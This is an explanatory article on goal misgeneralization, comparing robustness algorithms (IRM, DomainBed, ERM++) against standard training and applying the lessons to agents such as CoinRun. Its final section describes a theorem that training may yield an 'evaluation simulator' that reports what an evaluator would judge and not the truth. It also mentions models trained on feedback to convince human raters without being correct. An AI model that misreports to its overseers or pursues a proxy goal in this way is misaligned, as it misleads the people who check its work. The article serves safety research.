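# What the weak record of robustness algorithms implies for fixing goal misgeneralization

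## What are robustness algorithms, and what is goal misgeneralization?

A robustness algorithm trains a machine-learning system to keep working on data unlike its training data. Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal in a new setting, although its training rewarded the right one. Researchers have proposed many robustness algorithms, mostly for image classifiers, with disappointing results. If goal misgeneralization is related to the problem these algorithms address, better training algorithms may struggle to fix it too.

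### Standard training and spurious features

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into categories. Its developers give it labelled examples and adjust its internal numbers until its answers agree with the labels. Standard training, which the technical literature calls empirical risk minimization (ERM), does this in the plainest way: it pools all the examples and minimizes the average error on them. In symbols, it looks for the classifier *h* that gives the smallest value of

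$$\frac{\ell(h(x_1), y_1) + \ell(h(x_2), y_2) + \cdots + \ell(h(x_n), y_n)}{n}$$

where *x<sub>1</sub>* to *x<sub>n</sub>* are the *n* examples, *y<sub>1</sub>* to *y<sub>n</sub>* are their correct labels, and the loss *ℓ* is a number that grows as the answer gets worse. The quantity that training minimizes or maximizes, here the average loss, is the training objective.

This makes sense if later inputs resemble the training examples and arrive in similar proportions. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a paper on text classifiers, attributes the weakness of standard training to this assumption. The method exploits every correlation in the pooled data and cannot distinguish those that will last from those that will not. A difference between later situations and those in training is called a distribution shift, and inputs unlike the training inputs are called out-of-distribution.

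*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a well-known case in which Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They deliberately chose wolf pictures that all had snow in them. The classifier then labeled any picture with snow "wolf" and any picture without it "husky", whatever the animal looked like. Snow was a spurious feature, meaning that it predicted the right answer in training but does not in general.

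Standard training cannot rule this out. Suppose a training set holds 1,000 photographs, with every wolf on snow and every husky on grass. The rule "snow means wolf" and a rule based on the animal's build and muzzle both have zero average error. The training objective does not distinguish between them, so the network learns whichever is easier. If we add ten photographs of wolves on grass, the snow rule gets about 1% of the pictures wrong, and the rule the designers wanted now has a slightly lower average error. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) points out that a learner can use such counterexamples to stop relying on the spurious feature.

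### What a robustness algorithm does differently

A robustness algorithm typically keeps the labelled examples and changes the training objective. These algorithms are usually tested on domain generalization, where a model is trained on several known domains (photographs from several places, say) and then tested on a domain that was absent from training. The developer gets no examples from the new domain, not even unlabelled ones. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) that the algorithm therefore has to assume that something stays the same across all domains, old and new. Algorithms differ in what they assume stays the same and in how they estimate it.

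Suppose the wolf pictures come from three parks, with the same number from each. In the first park, 95% of the wolves stand on snow, in the second 80%, and in the third 60%. Standard training ignores which park each picture came from, so it finds one fairly strong correlation, with about 78% of wolves on snow. An algorithm that uses the park labels can detect that the link between snow and wolves varies across parks while the link between muzzle and wolves stays the same, and it can penalize the classifier for relying on snow.

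This works only if the parks differ. If 95% of the wolves stand on snow in all three, nothing in the data marks snow as unreliable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, makes this point with a toy model. It also warns against treating distribution shift as a single problem, since sometimes only the mix of inputs changes and sometimes the relation between input and correct answer changes too. No algorithm can protect against every possible shift, so each relies on a particular assumption about what will change.

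Newer algorithms look for stable features in more elaborate ways. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) adds a second term to the standard loss, which pushes the network to encode its data so that an automatic detector of distribution shift finds no shift. The hope is that features that pass this test are the stable ones. The paper reports good results on its own tests and notes that the method can fail when the detector is too weak. Encouraging first results are common in this field, but few of the algorithms have beaten standard training in careful comparisons by other researchers.

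### The coin at the end of the level

In reinforcement learning, developers train an agent, a program that acts in an environment rather than only giving answers as a classifier does. The agent receives a numerical reward depending on what happens, and training adjusts it to collect as much reward as possible. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) gave what they believed were the first explicit demonstrations that such an agent can stay skilful under distribution shift while pursuing the wrong goal.

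Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple platform game in which a program generates new levels. The agent starts at the left and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, which earns it a reward. In training, the coin was always at the far right end. After 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, the agent reached the coin reliably. The researchers then put it into levels where the coin was at a random, reachable spot. The agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level, occasionally bumping into the coin on the way.

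Those bumps do seem to have been accidents. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm, averaging the results over ten training runs, and also tried making the coin invisible. The agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not it could see the coin.

A follow-up test in the later version of the original paper suggests that the agent had learned to move right. This is a cruder goal than "go to where the coin used to be", which is how the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the result. In the test, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it ran straight through and kept going right. The training method also produces a critic, a component that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, and whether a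 coin was visible made no discernible difference to it. So the critic had learned something like "reach the wall", and neither it nor the acting part of the system had learned "get the coin".

### A definition, and how much it leaves open

In Koch and colleagues' definition, goal misgeneralization occurs when the environment changes and an agent still acts capably but earns little of its training reward, *R*, because it appears to optimize some other objective, *R′*. They first called this "objective robustness failure." *R* represents the designers' intended goal, and *R′* is a proxy goal. Shah and colleagues describe the same pattern as behaviour that fits both the intended goal and the proxy in training, but only the proxy at test.

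Both groups use "goal" to mean a description that predicts the agent's behaviour well. Neither claims that the agent has a goal in any richer sense, and there may be nothing inside the network that corresponds to the description.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek et al., 2025) adds the idea of situations in which the intended goal and the proxy goal call for different behaviour, which we can call distinguishing situations. They play the same role as the wolves on grass. If they are rare in training, an agent that follows the proxy loses very little reward, and ordinary training may well not correct it. The original CoinRun training levels contained none.

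Even when training data distinguishes the intended goal from another one, the difference can be too weak to affect what an agent learns. In a grid game that Shah and colleagues built, an agent earns points for apples, loses points when monsters catch it, and can pick up shields for protection. They trained it on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always around, and tested it on 200-step episodes. Once the monsters were gone, the agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. In principle it could have told the two goals apart, because it had been rewarded for apples and never for picking up a shield, but preferring shields had worked well enough in short episodes.

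### Two failures that look similar

An agent can also fail in a new setting by losing its capabilities. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the later version of the coin paper, Langosco, Koch and colleagues illustrate this by changing the contrast of the image the CoinRun agent sees. Another of Shah and colleagues' examples shows both this failure and goal misgeneralization in a single agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert bot. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that always chose a wrong sphere, the agent followed that bot skilfully and did worse than if it had done nothing, accumulating negative reward even though it could observe the reward. Safety researchers single out goal misgeneralization because a competent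 system can pursue a wrong goal effectively, whereas the damage an incompetent one does is mostly accidental.

The later version of the coin paper gives the boundary some mathematical form by calculating whether a goal-seeking agent or a mere input-output device better explains a given path through a grid world. In simulated examples, the calculation assigned a probability of 0.9999 to "agent" for paths that led competently to the wrong place, and about 0.07 for paths that broke down into random moves. However, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) observes, the definition never specifies how low the reward has to be. Shah and colleagues also require that the system be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting.

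A wrongly specified reward is a different problem, in which the designers reward something other than what they want. Bengio and colleagues mention an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators but no better at being correct. In CoinRun, the reward was correctly specified. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) stresses that the agent received it if and only if it collected the coin. An agent with a wrongly specified reward scores well while misbehaving, whereas the coin agent scored badly on the same reward it was trained with, so the score during the bad behaviour distinguishes the two problems.

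It can be hard to tell whether a language model's behavior is goal misgeneralization. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. That might be goal misgeneralization, if the raters had seen few such questions and would have rated the answer poorly. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first, so they might have approved of it. Shah and colleagues do not settle the question.

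They give a cleaner example using Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. Its prompt contained ten example dialogues in which a computer evaluates an expression such as *j + o − 6*, asking the user for the value of each unknown before it answers. Each expression had exactly two unknowns. Gopher also handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but when given 6 + 2, which has none, it asked "What's 6?" The intended goal was to compute the answer with as few questions as possible, and the prompt told Gopher to give the value once all variables were known. However, the ten dialogues were equally consistent with a proxy goal of asking at least one question and then computing the answer. Gopher picked up the pattern from its prompt, without any reinforcement learning.

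Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so the examples are poor evidence of how often it happens outside such demonstrations.

### Why one record might bear on the other

The researchers who demonstrated goal misgeneralization class it as a form of out-of-distribution robustness failure. Shah and colleagues include the husky classifier among their examples, with "detect snow" as the goal it wrongly learned. In training, the coin appeared at the right-hand end of the level, much as wolves appeared with snow. In both cases the goal or rule was underdetermined, meaning that the training data fit more than one equally well. Koch and colleagues suggest that one family of robustness algorithms, those that look for relations that hold across varied training environments, might help an agent learn the true cause of its reward.

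The poor record of these algorithms on classifiers may not predict that they will do poorly on goals. Goal misgeneralization is only one part of the broader robustness problem, and it could be easier or harder than the whole. Koch and colleagues also say that when several patterns explain the training data equally well, developers may have to supply more information to specify which one they mean. For example, a robustness algorithm that only reprocesses the original CoinRun levels can't learn from them that the coin matters and the wall does not.

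That gives a way to compare the four kinds of fix that researchers have tried or proposed. For the coin agent, they could keep the levels and change the training algorithm. They could change the training data, for instance by sometimes putting the coin elsewhere, which reduced the failure in Koch and colleagues' tests. They could start from a network already trained on a large body of other material (pretraining), and hope that this gives it better information about what people usually want from coins. Or they could use interpretability, methods that read or edit what a network represents internally, to try to find whatever makes the agent go right and remove it. Moving the coin clearly adds information about the intended goal, but it is much less clear whether the other three fixes do so or only rework what was already in the training data.

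## How have robustness algorithms done against standard training?

The case against robustness algorithms comes mainly from one large 2020 comparison, in which no algorithm beat standard training by more than a percentage point on average. Later work has mostly supported this result. The main objection is that a robust classifier may not score higher than a standard one on most of the datasets in the comparison.

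### Three families of algorithm

Feature-matching algorithms try to make a network's internal features statistically alike in every training domain, in the hope that a classifier built on those features will also work in a new one. CORAL matches the means and covariances of the features. DANN trains a second network to predict the domain from the features, and trains the first network to produce features that make this prediction harder.

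Invariance penalties raise the training loss of a classifier whose reliability varies between domains, as in the example of the three parks. The best known is invariant risk minimization (IRM), which tries to learn features for which the same final classifier is optimal in every domain.

Worst-group methods, such as group DRO, give extra weight to the domain or group with the largest error. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) shows their appeal with a toy example of two rules. The first is wrong 30% of the time in every domain. The second is never wrong in half of the domains and wrong 50% of the time in the other half. Standard training picks the second rule because its average error is only 25%. A worst-group method would pick the first because its error in its worst domain is 30%, compared with 50% for the second.

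### The DomainBed comparison

Before 2020 it was hard to tell whether any of this worked. Researchers had used different datasets, networks and tuning procedures, and some never explained how they chose their settings, so they may have chosen them by looking at the test data. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* introduced a common test suite called DomainBed. In the first version of the paper, from July 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared standard training with eight alternatives on seven image datasets. (The version published in 2021 covers more algorithms and has slightly different averages.)

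The datasets vary a lot. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, and Office-Home and DomainNet also mix image styles. Terra Incognita has camera-trap pictures of wildlife from four locations, and VLCS combines four existing photo collections. The other two, Rotated MNIST and Colored MNIST, are artificial variations on a standard set of handwritten digits.

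For each dataset, the researchers hid each domain in turn, trained on the others, and tested on the hidden one. Every algorithm used the same network on a given dataset and was tuned with 20 random draws of its settings for each hidden domain. The researchers repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total.

Someone still has to choose among the 20 resulting models, and without data from the new domain there is no obviously right way to do it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried three rules:

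- Keep back a fifth of the images from each training domain, and pick the model that does best on them.
- Leave out one training domain at a time, and pick the settings that do best on the domains left out.
- Pick the model that does best on some images from the test domain itself. A real developer could not do this, and they do not consider it a valid way to benchmark algorithms, but it gives some idea of how much room there is for improvement.

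The table gives the average accuracy over all seven datasets, in percent.

| Images used to choose the model | Standard training | Best alternative | Weakest alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the training domains | 67.0 | 67.2 (CORAL) | 65.5 (group DRO) |
| From a left-out training domain | 63.8 | 64.7 (MMD) | 61.1 (C-DANN) |
| From the test domain | 68.9 | 69.4 (MMD) | 68.2 (DANN) |

MMD and C-DANN are both feature-matching algorithms. The leads are small, and no algorithm leads under every rule.

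Standard training also beat the best results other researchers had published for their own algorithms, scoring 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS and 67.5% against 65.5% on Office-Home. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that a larger network, more varied distortions of the training images, and careful tuning explain the difference. They point out that the rival algorithms might benefit from the same treatment, so the result does not refute the earlier papers, but it does mean that many reported improvements came from comparisons with a weak baseline.

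### Choosing the model is part of the method

They also concluded that an algorithm is incomplete without a procedure for choosing its settings. Colored MNIST shows why. In two of its three domains, each colour usually goes with one label, and in the third the relation is reversed. A classifier that relies on colour does well on the first two and terribly on the third.

When the researchers chose models using images from the training domains, IRM averaged 51.8% on this dataset and standard training 52.0%. When they chose using images from the test domain, IRM rose to 70.2% and standard training to 58.5%. So IRM could produce a much better classifier, but the researchers could not identify it using the training domains alone. Selecting for accuracy on those domains tends to favour a model that exploits colour, because colour predicts the label there. Finding the better settings took up to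 20 evaluations on the test domain, which provided extra information about which feature to trust.

Colored MNIST also has a large effect on the overall averages. When the researchers used the test domain to select models, IRM's average over all seven datasets was slightly higher than standard training's (69.2% against 68.9%), but its average over the other six was almost two points lower. MMD's two leads in the table also disappear without Colored MNIST.

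### Better tuning of standard training

The DomainBed baseline removed most of the earlier gains, but it could itself have been stronger. *ERM++* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2023) keeps standard training's objective and improves nearly everything around it. It trains for longer, with an automatic rule for when to stop, and then retrains on all the data, including the images held back for validation. It also starts from better pretrained weights, trains the new final layer for a while before updating the rest of the network, and averages the network's weights over the course of training.

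On five of the DomainBed datasets (all but the two digit ones), this raised the average for standard training from 64.2% to 68.9%. The best earlier result in the same comparison was 68.1%, from combining MIRO, which keeps the network's features close to the pretrained ones, with SWAD, which averages weights. CORAL, the feature-matching algorithm that had done best in one of the DomainBed rankings, reached 64.5%, and DANN reached 62.6%.

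Improved standard training beat the best earlier method less convincingly than it beat the old baseline. Without retraining on all the data, Teterwak and colleagues got 67.7%, slightly below the earlier method's 68.1%, and the earlier methods did not use the better pretrained weights. In a fairer test that gave the special methods the same improvements, MIRO reached 69.4%, half a point above improved standard training, and DIWA reached 69.3%. DIWA had beaten the old baseline by almost four points, so most of its advantage seems to overlap with the gains from ordinary tuning and better starting weights. How much of that overlap comes from pretraining is a separate question.

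### Where the algorithms go wrong

Accuracy tables do not explain why an algorithm fails. Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, split a classifier's error on new domains into four parts:

$$e = e_0 + e_1 + e_2 + e_3$$

The split treats the network as two components, one that turns an image into features and a simple final classifier that turns features into an answer. Suppose that the network gets 2% of the training-domain images wrong. Now freeze the features and fit the best possible final classifier for the new domain alone, which gets 5% wrong there. The best single classifier for the old and new domains together gets 12% of the new domain wrong, and the classifier that training actually produced gets 30% wrong. Then:

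- *e<sub>0</sub>* is 2 points, the failure to fit the training data;
- *e<sub>1</sub>* is 3 points, because the features do not fully separate the categories in the new domain;
- *e<sub>2</sub>* is 7 points, because the features separate them differently in the old and new domains;
- *e<sub>3</sub>* is 18 points, because a better shared classifier existed and training did not find it.

Which part was largest depended on the algorithm, the dataset and the length of training. On a version of Colored MNIST in which every domain had its own random colours for the digits, most algorithms achieved their aim of learning features that didn't reveal which training domain an image came from. But unseen domains were still easy to tell apart from the training ones, and the error on unseen domains was usually above 80%. The features still separated the digits within each domain, so the problem was in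 *e<sub>2</sub>* and *e<sub>3</sub>*.

The one exception was an algorithm that penalizes statistical dependence between features and domains. With a penalty strength of about 1, it reduced the error on new domains to 9%, the same as its training error. At a strength of 0.1, the error never fell below 70%. Anyone using the algorithm would have to choose the right strength without seeing the new domain. In this case, a separate validation domain would have been a good guide, since accuracy on it tracked accuracy on the test domain almost perfectly.

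Camelyon17 is a more realistic dataset of lymph-node images from five hospitals, where the task is to detect tumours. Galstyan and colleagues found essentially no correlation between accuracy on its validation hospital and accuracy on its test hospital. They also found that, as training went on, the features became more alike across all hospitals, including the unseen ones, but also became worse at separating tumour from normal tissue in the unseen hospitals. This happened even under standard training, which has no term to make features more alike across hospitals.

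The researchers then took a network pretrained on general photographs, froze its features, and trained only the final classifier. Standard training had an error of 7.7% on the test hospital, compared with 28.7% for a network trained from scratch. Group DRO got 7.8% and IRM 8.1%, so the robustness algorithms did no better than standard training here. The two networks differed in more than their starting point, so pretraining may not explain the whole gap, and the researchers say it is unclear whether invariance caused the poor features. Still, on both datasets, making the training domains look alike did not guarantee good performance on other domains.

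### The record in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still treat the DomainBed result as roughly current. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) calls the strength of standard training on pooled data a "persistent puzzle" and notes similar findings on other benchmarks, including WILDS. WILDS is a collection of datasets, including Camelyon17, with shifts that arise in practice. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) cites the DomainBed finding as the reason for its parallel comparison on models that combine several types of input.

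New algorithms are still reported to beat standard training. One is EQRM, which aims for low error in a chosen share of domains, such as 90%, as a compromise between targeting the average domain and targeting the worst one. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that EQRM beat standard training and most other methods on the DomainBed averages, but cautions that comparing averages alone can be misleading.

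Newer methods are also sometimes compared with weak baselines. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) compares its method with scores from earlier papers, including 85.5% for standard training on PACS. Teterwak and colleagues had already reached 89.8% with standard training on the same benchmark, so a new method that beats 85.5% has not necessarily beaten a well-tuned baseline. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made much the same complaint in 2020.

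### Can the benchmarks reward a robust classifier?

The most serious objection to this record is that, even if the scores are accurate, they may not measure how well an algorithm teaches a model to ignore unreliable clues. Suppose we train a wolf classifier on photos from parks where wolves usually stand on snow, then test it in a new park where 80% of them do. Snow is still a useful clue there, so an algorithm that taught the classifier to ignore it would discard helpful information and could easily score worse than standard training. It would score better only in a park where snow is a misleading clue.

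Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most of the popular benchmarks resemble the snowy park. Their evidence is a pattern called accuracy on the line. If we plot many models' accuracy on the training domains against their accuracy on the new domain, the points often lie close to a rising line. But a model that exploits a spurious feature should gain accuracy on the training domains and lose it on the new one, so if the two accuracies reliably rise together, relying on spurious features probably doesn't reduce accuracy on the new domain. The researchers derive conditions under which a shift does reveal such reliance, and show that the rising line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they checked still showed the line.

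Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that researchers trained to detect collapsed lungs. The model picked up on chest tubes, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. A benchmark for this problem would have to include patients for whom the tube is a bad clue, because otherwise a model that had learned to spot tubes would score very well.

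A follow-up complicates the claim that the benchmarks contain no harmful shifts. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such shifts inside the existing test sets. They use a formal version of the line:

$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{train}}(f)) - a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f))\right| \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every model } f$$

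acc<sub>train</sub> is a model's accuracy on unseen images from the training domains, and acc<sub>new</sub> is its accuracy on the new domain. *Φ<sup>−1</sup>* is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, and it stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The tolerance is *ε*. If *a* is positive, the two accuracies rise together, and if it is negative, one falls as the other rises.

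The researchers trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and searched for subsets of test images on which the correlation between the two accuracies was negative. They found such subsets in every dataset they examined. The largest was about 6% of the test images for PACS, 25% for Terra Incognita, 30% for VLCS, and about three quarters for a chest X-ray dataset. The correlation was 0.86 over all the X-rays and −0.60 in that subset.

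A search like this might find a negative correlation by luck, so the researchers measured the correlations on models they had not used in the search. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the most frequently misclassified images showed almost none, which suggests that the search was not just selecting difficult images. In Terra Incognita, it tended to select bobcats that were partly hidden or photographed in infrared and leave out those in the centre of a daylight image. The study varied the networks, their pretraining and their settings, so it doesn't show whether robustness algorithms would do better on these subsets.

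If the clues that predict labels in the training images mostly work in the test images too, we should expect even an effective algorithm to roughly tie with standard training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had some doubts about the datasets themselves, noting that Colored MNIST was the only one of their seven in which the domain changes the relation between image and label, and that anyone who really wanted to classify cartoons would just collect a few labelled cartoons. The averages over natural images are therefore poor evidence that the algorithms fail to remove spurious features or that standard training is robust to them.

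The objection doesn't excuse the algorithms' weak results, because they also struggled where the clue does reverse. On Colored MNIST, all nine methods in DomainBed scored between 51.5% and 52.0% when the researchers selected models on the training domains. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that its baseline algorithms did well on the two domains with the usual colours and badly on the reversed one. Adding another training domain with the usual relation between colour and label left a wide gap, while adding one with the reversed relation mostly closed it. Colored MNIST is a small, artificial dataset, and it is weaker evidence than the seven datasets seemed to be. But it is closer to the situation of the CoinRun agent, for which the end of the level stopped being a good guide to the coin.

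On benchmarks where labels mark the spurious feature, worst-group methods often do much better than standard training on rare combinations, such as waterbirds on land. If every training picture of a bird is also labelled with its background, these methods can pick out the few waterbirds on land and give them more weight. Other kinds of information can help too. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) uses a small number of unlabelled images from the test domain, and reports accuracy gains over standard training of 38.9% on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds on land and water backgrounds, and 49.5% on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. Most of the other methods in that comparison generalized poorly, and some did worse than standard training, although they were also allowed to use unlabelled test images.

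## Does the cause of their failure also apply to learned goals?

The DomainBed comparison only covered image classifiers, so on its own it is weak evidence about agents. It becomes much stronger evidence if the algorithms failed for a reason that applies to goals as well. The obvious candidate is underdetermination, and a pessimist could argue as follows:

1. The training data fit several rules, only one of which is the intended rule.
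2. A new training objective, applied to the same data, adds no fact about which rule is the intended one.
3. Learned goals are underdetermined in the same way, because the training rewards fit both the intended goal and a proxy goal.
4. So new objectives alone will not secure the intended goal.

The claim about new objectives turns out to be too strong as it stands, and a lot depends on what "secure" means.

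### Why standard training follows colour

Colored MNIST, the DomainBed dataset in which the spurious clue reverses, is simple enough that we can check the argument with arithmetic. It comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), which also introduced the IRM penalty. Their version has two training domains and one test domain. Each picture shows a handwritten digit, and the task is to say whether the digit is in the group 0–4 or 5–9. The researchers flipped a random quarter of the labels, so the digit's shape matches the label 75% of the time in every domain. They then coloured each digit red or green. Colour matches the label 90% of the time in one training domain and 80% in the other, but only 10% at test.

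Suppose we pool 1,000 pictures from each training domain. Colour gives the right label for 1,700 of the 2,000 pictures and shape for 1,500. The two clues conflict in 650 pictures, and colour is right in 425 of those. So a classifier that minimizes average error should use colour whenever the clues conflict. Colour may also be easier for a network to detect, but a classifier with standard training would learn to rely on it even if it weren't, because colour predicts the label better on the pooled pictures.

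Arjovsky and colleagues trained a network in the standard way, and it was right 87.4% of the time on the training domains and 17.1% at test. When they removed the colour from the pictures, a network trained the same way was right about 73% of the time on both.

In this example, the pooled data fit the wrong rule better than the intended one, so the premise that the data fit several rules understates the problem.

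### How the invariance penalty rejects colour

Pooling discards the domain labels. IRM uses them to check whether one final classifier is best in every domain, and in its practical version, training minimizes

$$\sum_{e} R_e(f) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{e} \left( \frac{d}{dw} R_e(w \cdot f)\Big|_{w=1} \right)^2$$

Here *R<sub>e</sub>(f)* is the average loss of the network *f* in domain *e*, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The number *w* multiplies the network's output and is fixed at 1. The penalty measures whether raising or lowering *w* slightly would reduce the loss in each domain. If it would, the network's predictions are underconfident or overconfident in that domain.

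*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces the problem to two bits, one for shape and one for colour. Let the label be +1 or −1, and let the loss be half the squared difference between output and label. A rule that uses only colour does best on the pooled pictures if it outputs +0.7 for one colour and −0.7 for the other, but the best outputs are ±0.8 in the first domain and ±0.6 in the second. The slopes in the penalty are therefore −0.07 and +0.07, and their squares add up to a penalty of 0.0098. A rule that uses only shape does best with outputs of ±0.5 in both domains, so its penalty is zero.

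| | Loss, colour rule | Penalty, colour rule | Loss, shape rule | Penalty, shape rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour matches 90% and 80% | 0.51 | 0.0098 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Colour matches 90% and 90% | 0.36 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The losses are sums over the two training domains. In the first row, the colour rule has the lower loss when *λ* is zero, and the shape rule has the lower loss once *λ* is above about 24.5. Rules that mix the two clues complicate this comparison, but Kamath and colleagues report that among rules with a penalty of exactly zero, the best one uses shape alone. The penalty also worked on the actual pictures, where the network scored 70.8% on the training domains and 66.9% at test.

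Somebody still has to choose *λ*, and the DomainBed results on this dataset suggest that accuracy on the training domains is a poor guide.

### When the penalty has nothing to work with

Suppose that colour matches the label 90% of the time in both training domains (second row of the table). The colour rule outputs ±0.8, which is the best setting in both, so its penalty is zero. Its loss is less than half that of the shape rule, and no value of *λ* changes the result. The two domains are statistically identical, so the best classifier for one is also the best for the other, and IRM gives the same answer as standard training. Arjovsky and colleagues likewise warn that two random subsets of one dataset do not count as diverse domains.

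In this case, a new objective adds no fact about the intended rule. That is less true of the original 90% and 80% version, where the domain labels contain relevant information that standard training ignores. Developers sometimes destroy such information. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of the original MNIST dataset, whose makers took digits from different writers under different conditions and then carefully shuffled them.

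The penalty also relies on the assumption that the intended rule is the stable one, which nothing in the pictures supports. If colour had matched the label 90% of the time in both domains, while shape had matched it 75% of the time in one and 65% in the other, the same penalty would have counted against shape. So the premise needs to be weakened to the claim that a new objective cannot supply a fact about the intended rule that is missing from both the data and the designer's assumptions. The weaker premise is still a problem for the coin agent.

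### The same test on CoinRun

Arjovsky and colleagues suggest in passing that one could treat the episodes of reinforcement learning as different domains and learn whatever behaviour leads to reward in all of them. In CoinRun, this would not distinguish "get the coin" from "go to the right-hand end", even though the levels vary so much. The coin never moved in training, so both goals led to the reward equally reliably. An invariance penalty would be zero for both, just as it was zero for colour when both domains stood at 90%. Langosco and colleagues make a similar point about the game, whose designers built it to be diverse but did not vary the coin's position, as the agent needed.

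In Colored MNIST, the intended rule gets a quarter of the labels wrong, so a spurious feature can predict the training labels better. In CoinRun, however, the reward is correct and a skilful agent that goes for the coin always collects it, so a proxy goal can at best tie with the intended goal in training. If the two goals call for different behavior in enough of the levels, ordinary reward maximization will favor the intended goal without an added penalty.

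Two of the papers on invariance support this. Arjovsky and colleagues note that when some rule makes no errors in any domain, standard training can find it by driving the training error to zero, although it may need data from a great many domains. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) argue that standard training should do as well as the invariance methods if the training domains roughly cover the range of possible ones.

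An invariance penalty therefore has a fairly narrow role in fixing goals. It can't help if no level separates the coin from the wall, and it may be unnecessary if many levels do. It could still help when such levels exist but are rare, which is also the case regret-based training is meant for.

Keys and Chests, another game that Langosco and colleagues used, is a case like that. The agent needs a key to open each chest and earns a reward only for opening chests. They trained it in mazes with twice as many chests as keys and tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to pick up the pictures of collected keys in the corner of the screen. As with the agent that kept collecting shields, the training rewards distinguished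 the intended goal from the learned one to some extent. The premise that learned goals are underdetermined is exactly right for CoinRun but only roughly right for Keys and Chests, where a better training method might have extracted more information about the intended goal from the same data.

### A proof about ambiguous goals

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn the part of the argument about goals into a short proof. It uses two definitions, both about reward functions and policies (a policy is a rule for choosing actions):

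- A training environment is ambiguous between two reward functions if, in every training situation, exactly the same policies are optimal for both.
- A proxy reward diverges substantially from the intended one if there is some possible situation in which every policy that is optimal for the proxy does very badly by the intended reward. (They do not put a number on "very badly".)

Their lemma applies when the training environment is ambiguous between the intended reward and a proxy that diverges substantially from it. If the training method may produce any agent that behaves optimally in the training situations, then it may produce one that misgeneralizes, pursuing the proxy in new situations.

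The proof uses an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly everywhere. The proxy and the intended reward share their optimal policies in the training situations, so the agent's behaviour there is also optimal for the intended reward, and it is one of the agents that training may produce. Because the proxy diverges, there is a situation outside training in which this agent does very badly by the intended reward.

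The proof requires an exact tie. A single training situation in which the optimal policies differ would break the tie, but agents such as the key collector can go wrong without one. The original CoinRun levels come close to an exact tie. The proof also assumes that agents behave optimally in every training situation, which real agents rarely do.

The lemma's most important assumption is that training may produce *any* agent that is optimal in training. Given this, its conclusion follows almost immediately, because one of those agents is bad. The lemma is useful mainly because it shows how much depends on this assumption. It also applies very widely, because what Friedl and colleagues call a training strategy includes the reward, the choice of training data and the learning algorithm, so new robustness algorithms are covered too. To escape the lemma, a robustness algorithm would have to make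 the bad agents less likely to come out of training.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

The paper's main theorem is about honesty. "Eliciting latent knowledge" is the problem of training an AI system to report what it believes, including about things its developers cannot check. Suppose an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and every label used in training is right. A model could learn to predict either whether the code is correct or whether the engineer would call it correct. The two predictions match in training, but they differ on code whose bugs are too subtle for the engineer to find. Friedl and colleagues call a model that predicts the engineer's judgment an evaluation simulator.

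According to the theorem, training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent if three things are true:

- The evaluator makes no mistakes in training.
- The evaluator would make mistakes in some situation outside it.
- The training strategy is "indifferent" between agents that are optimal in training.

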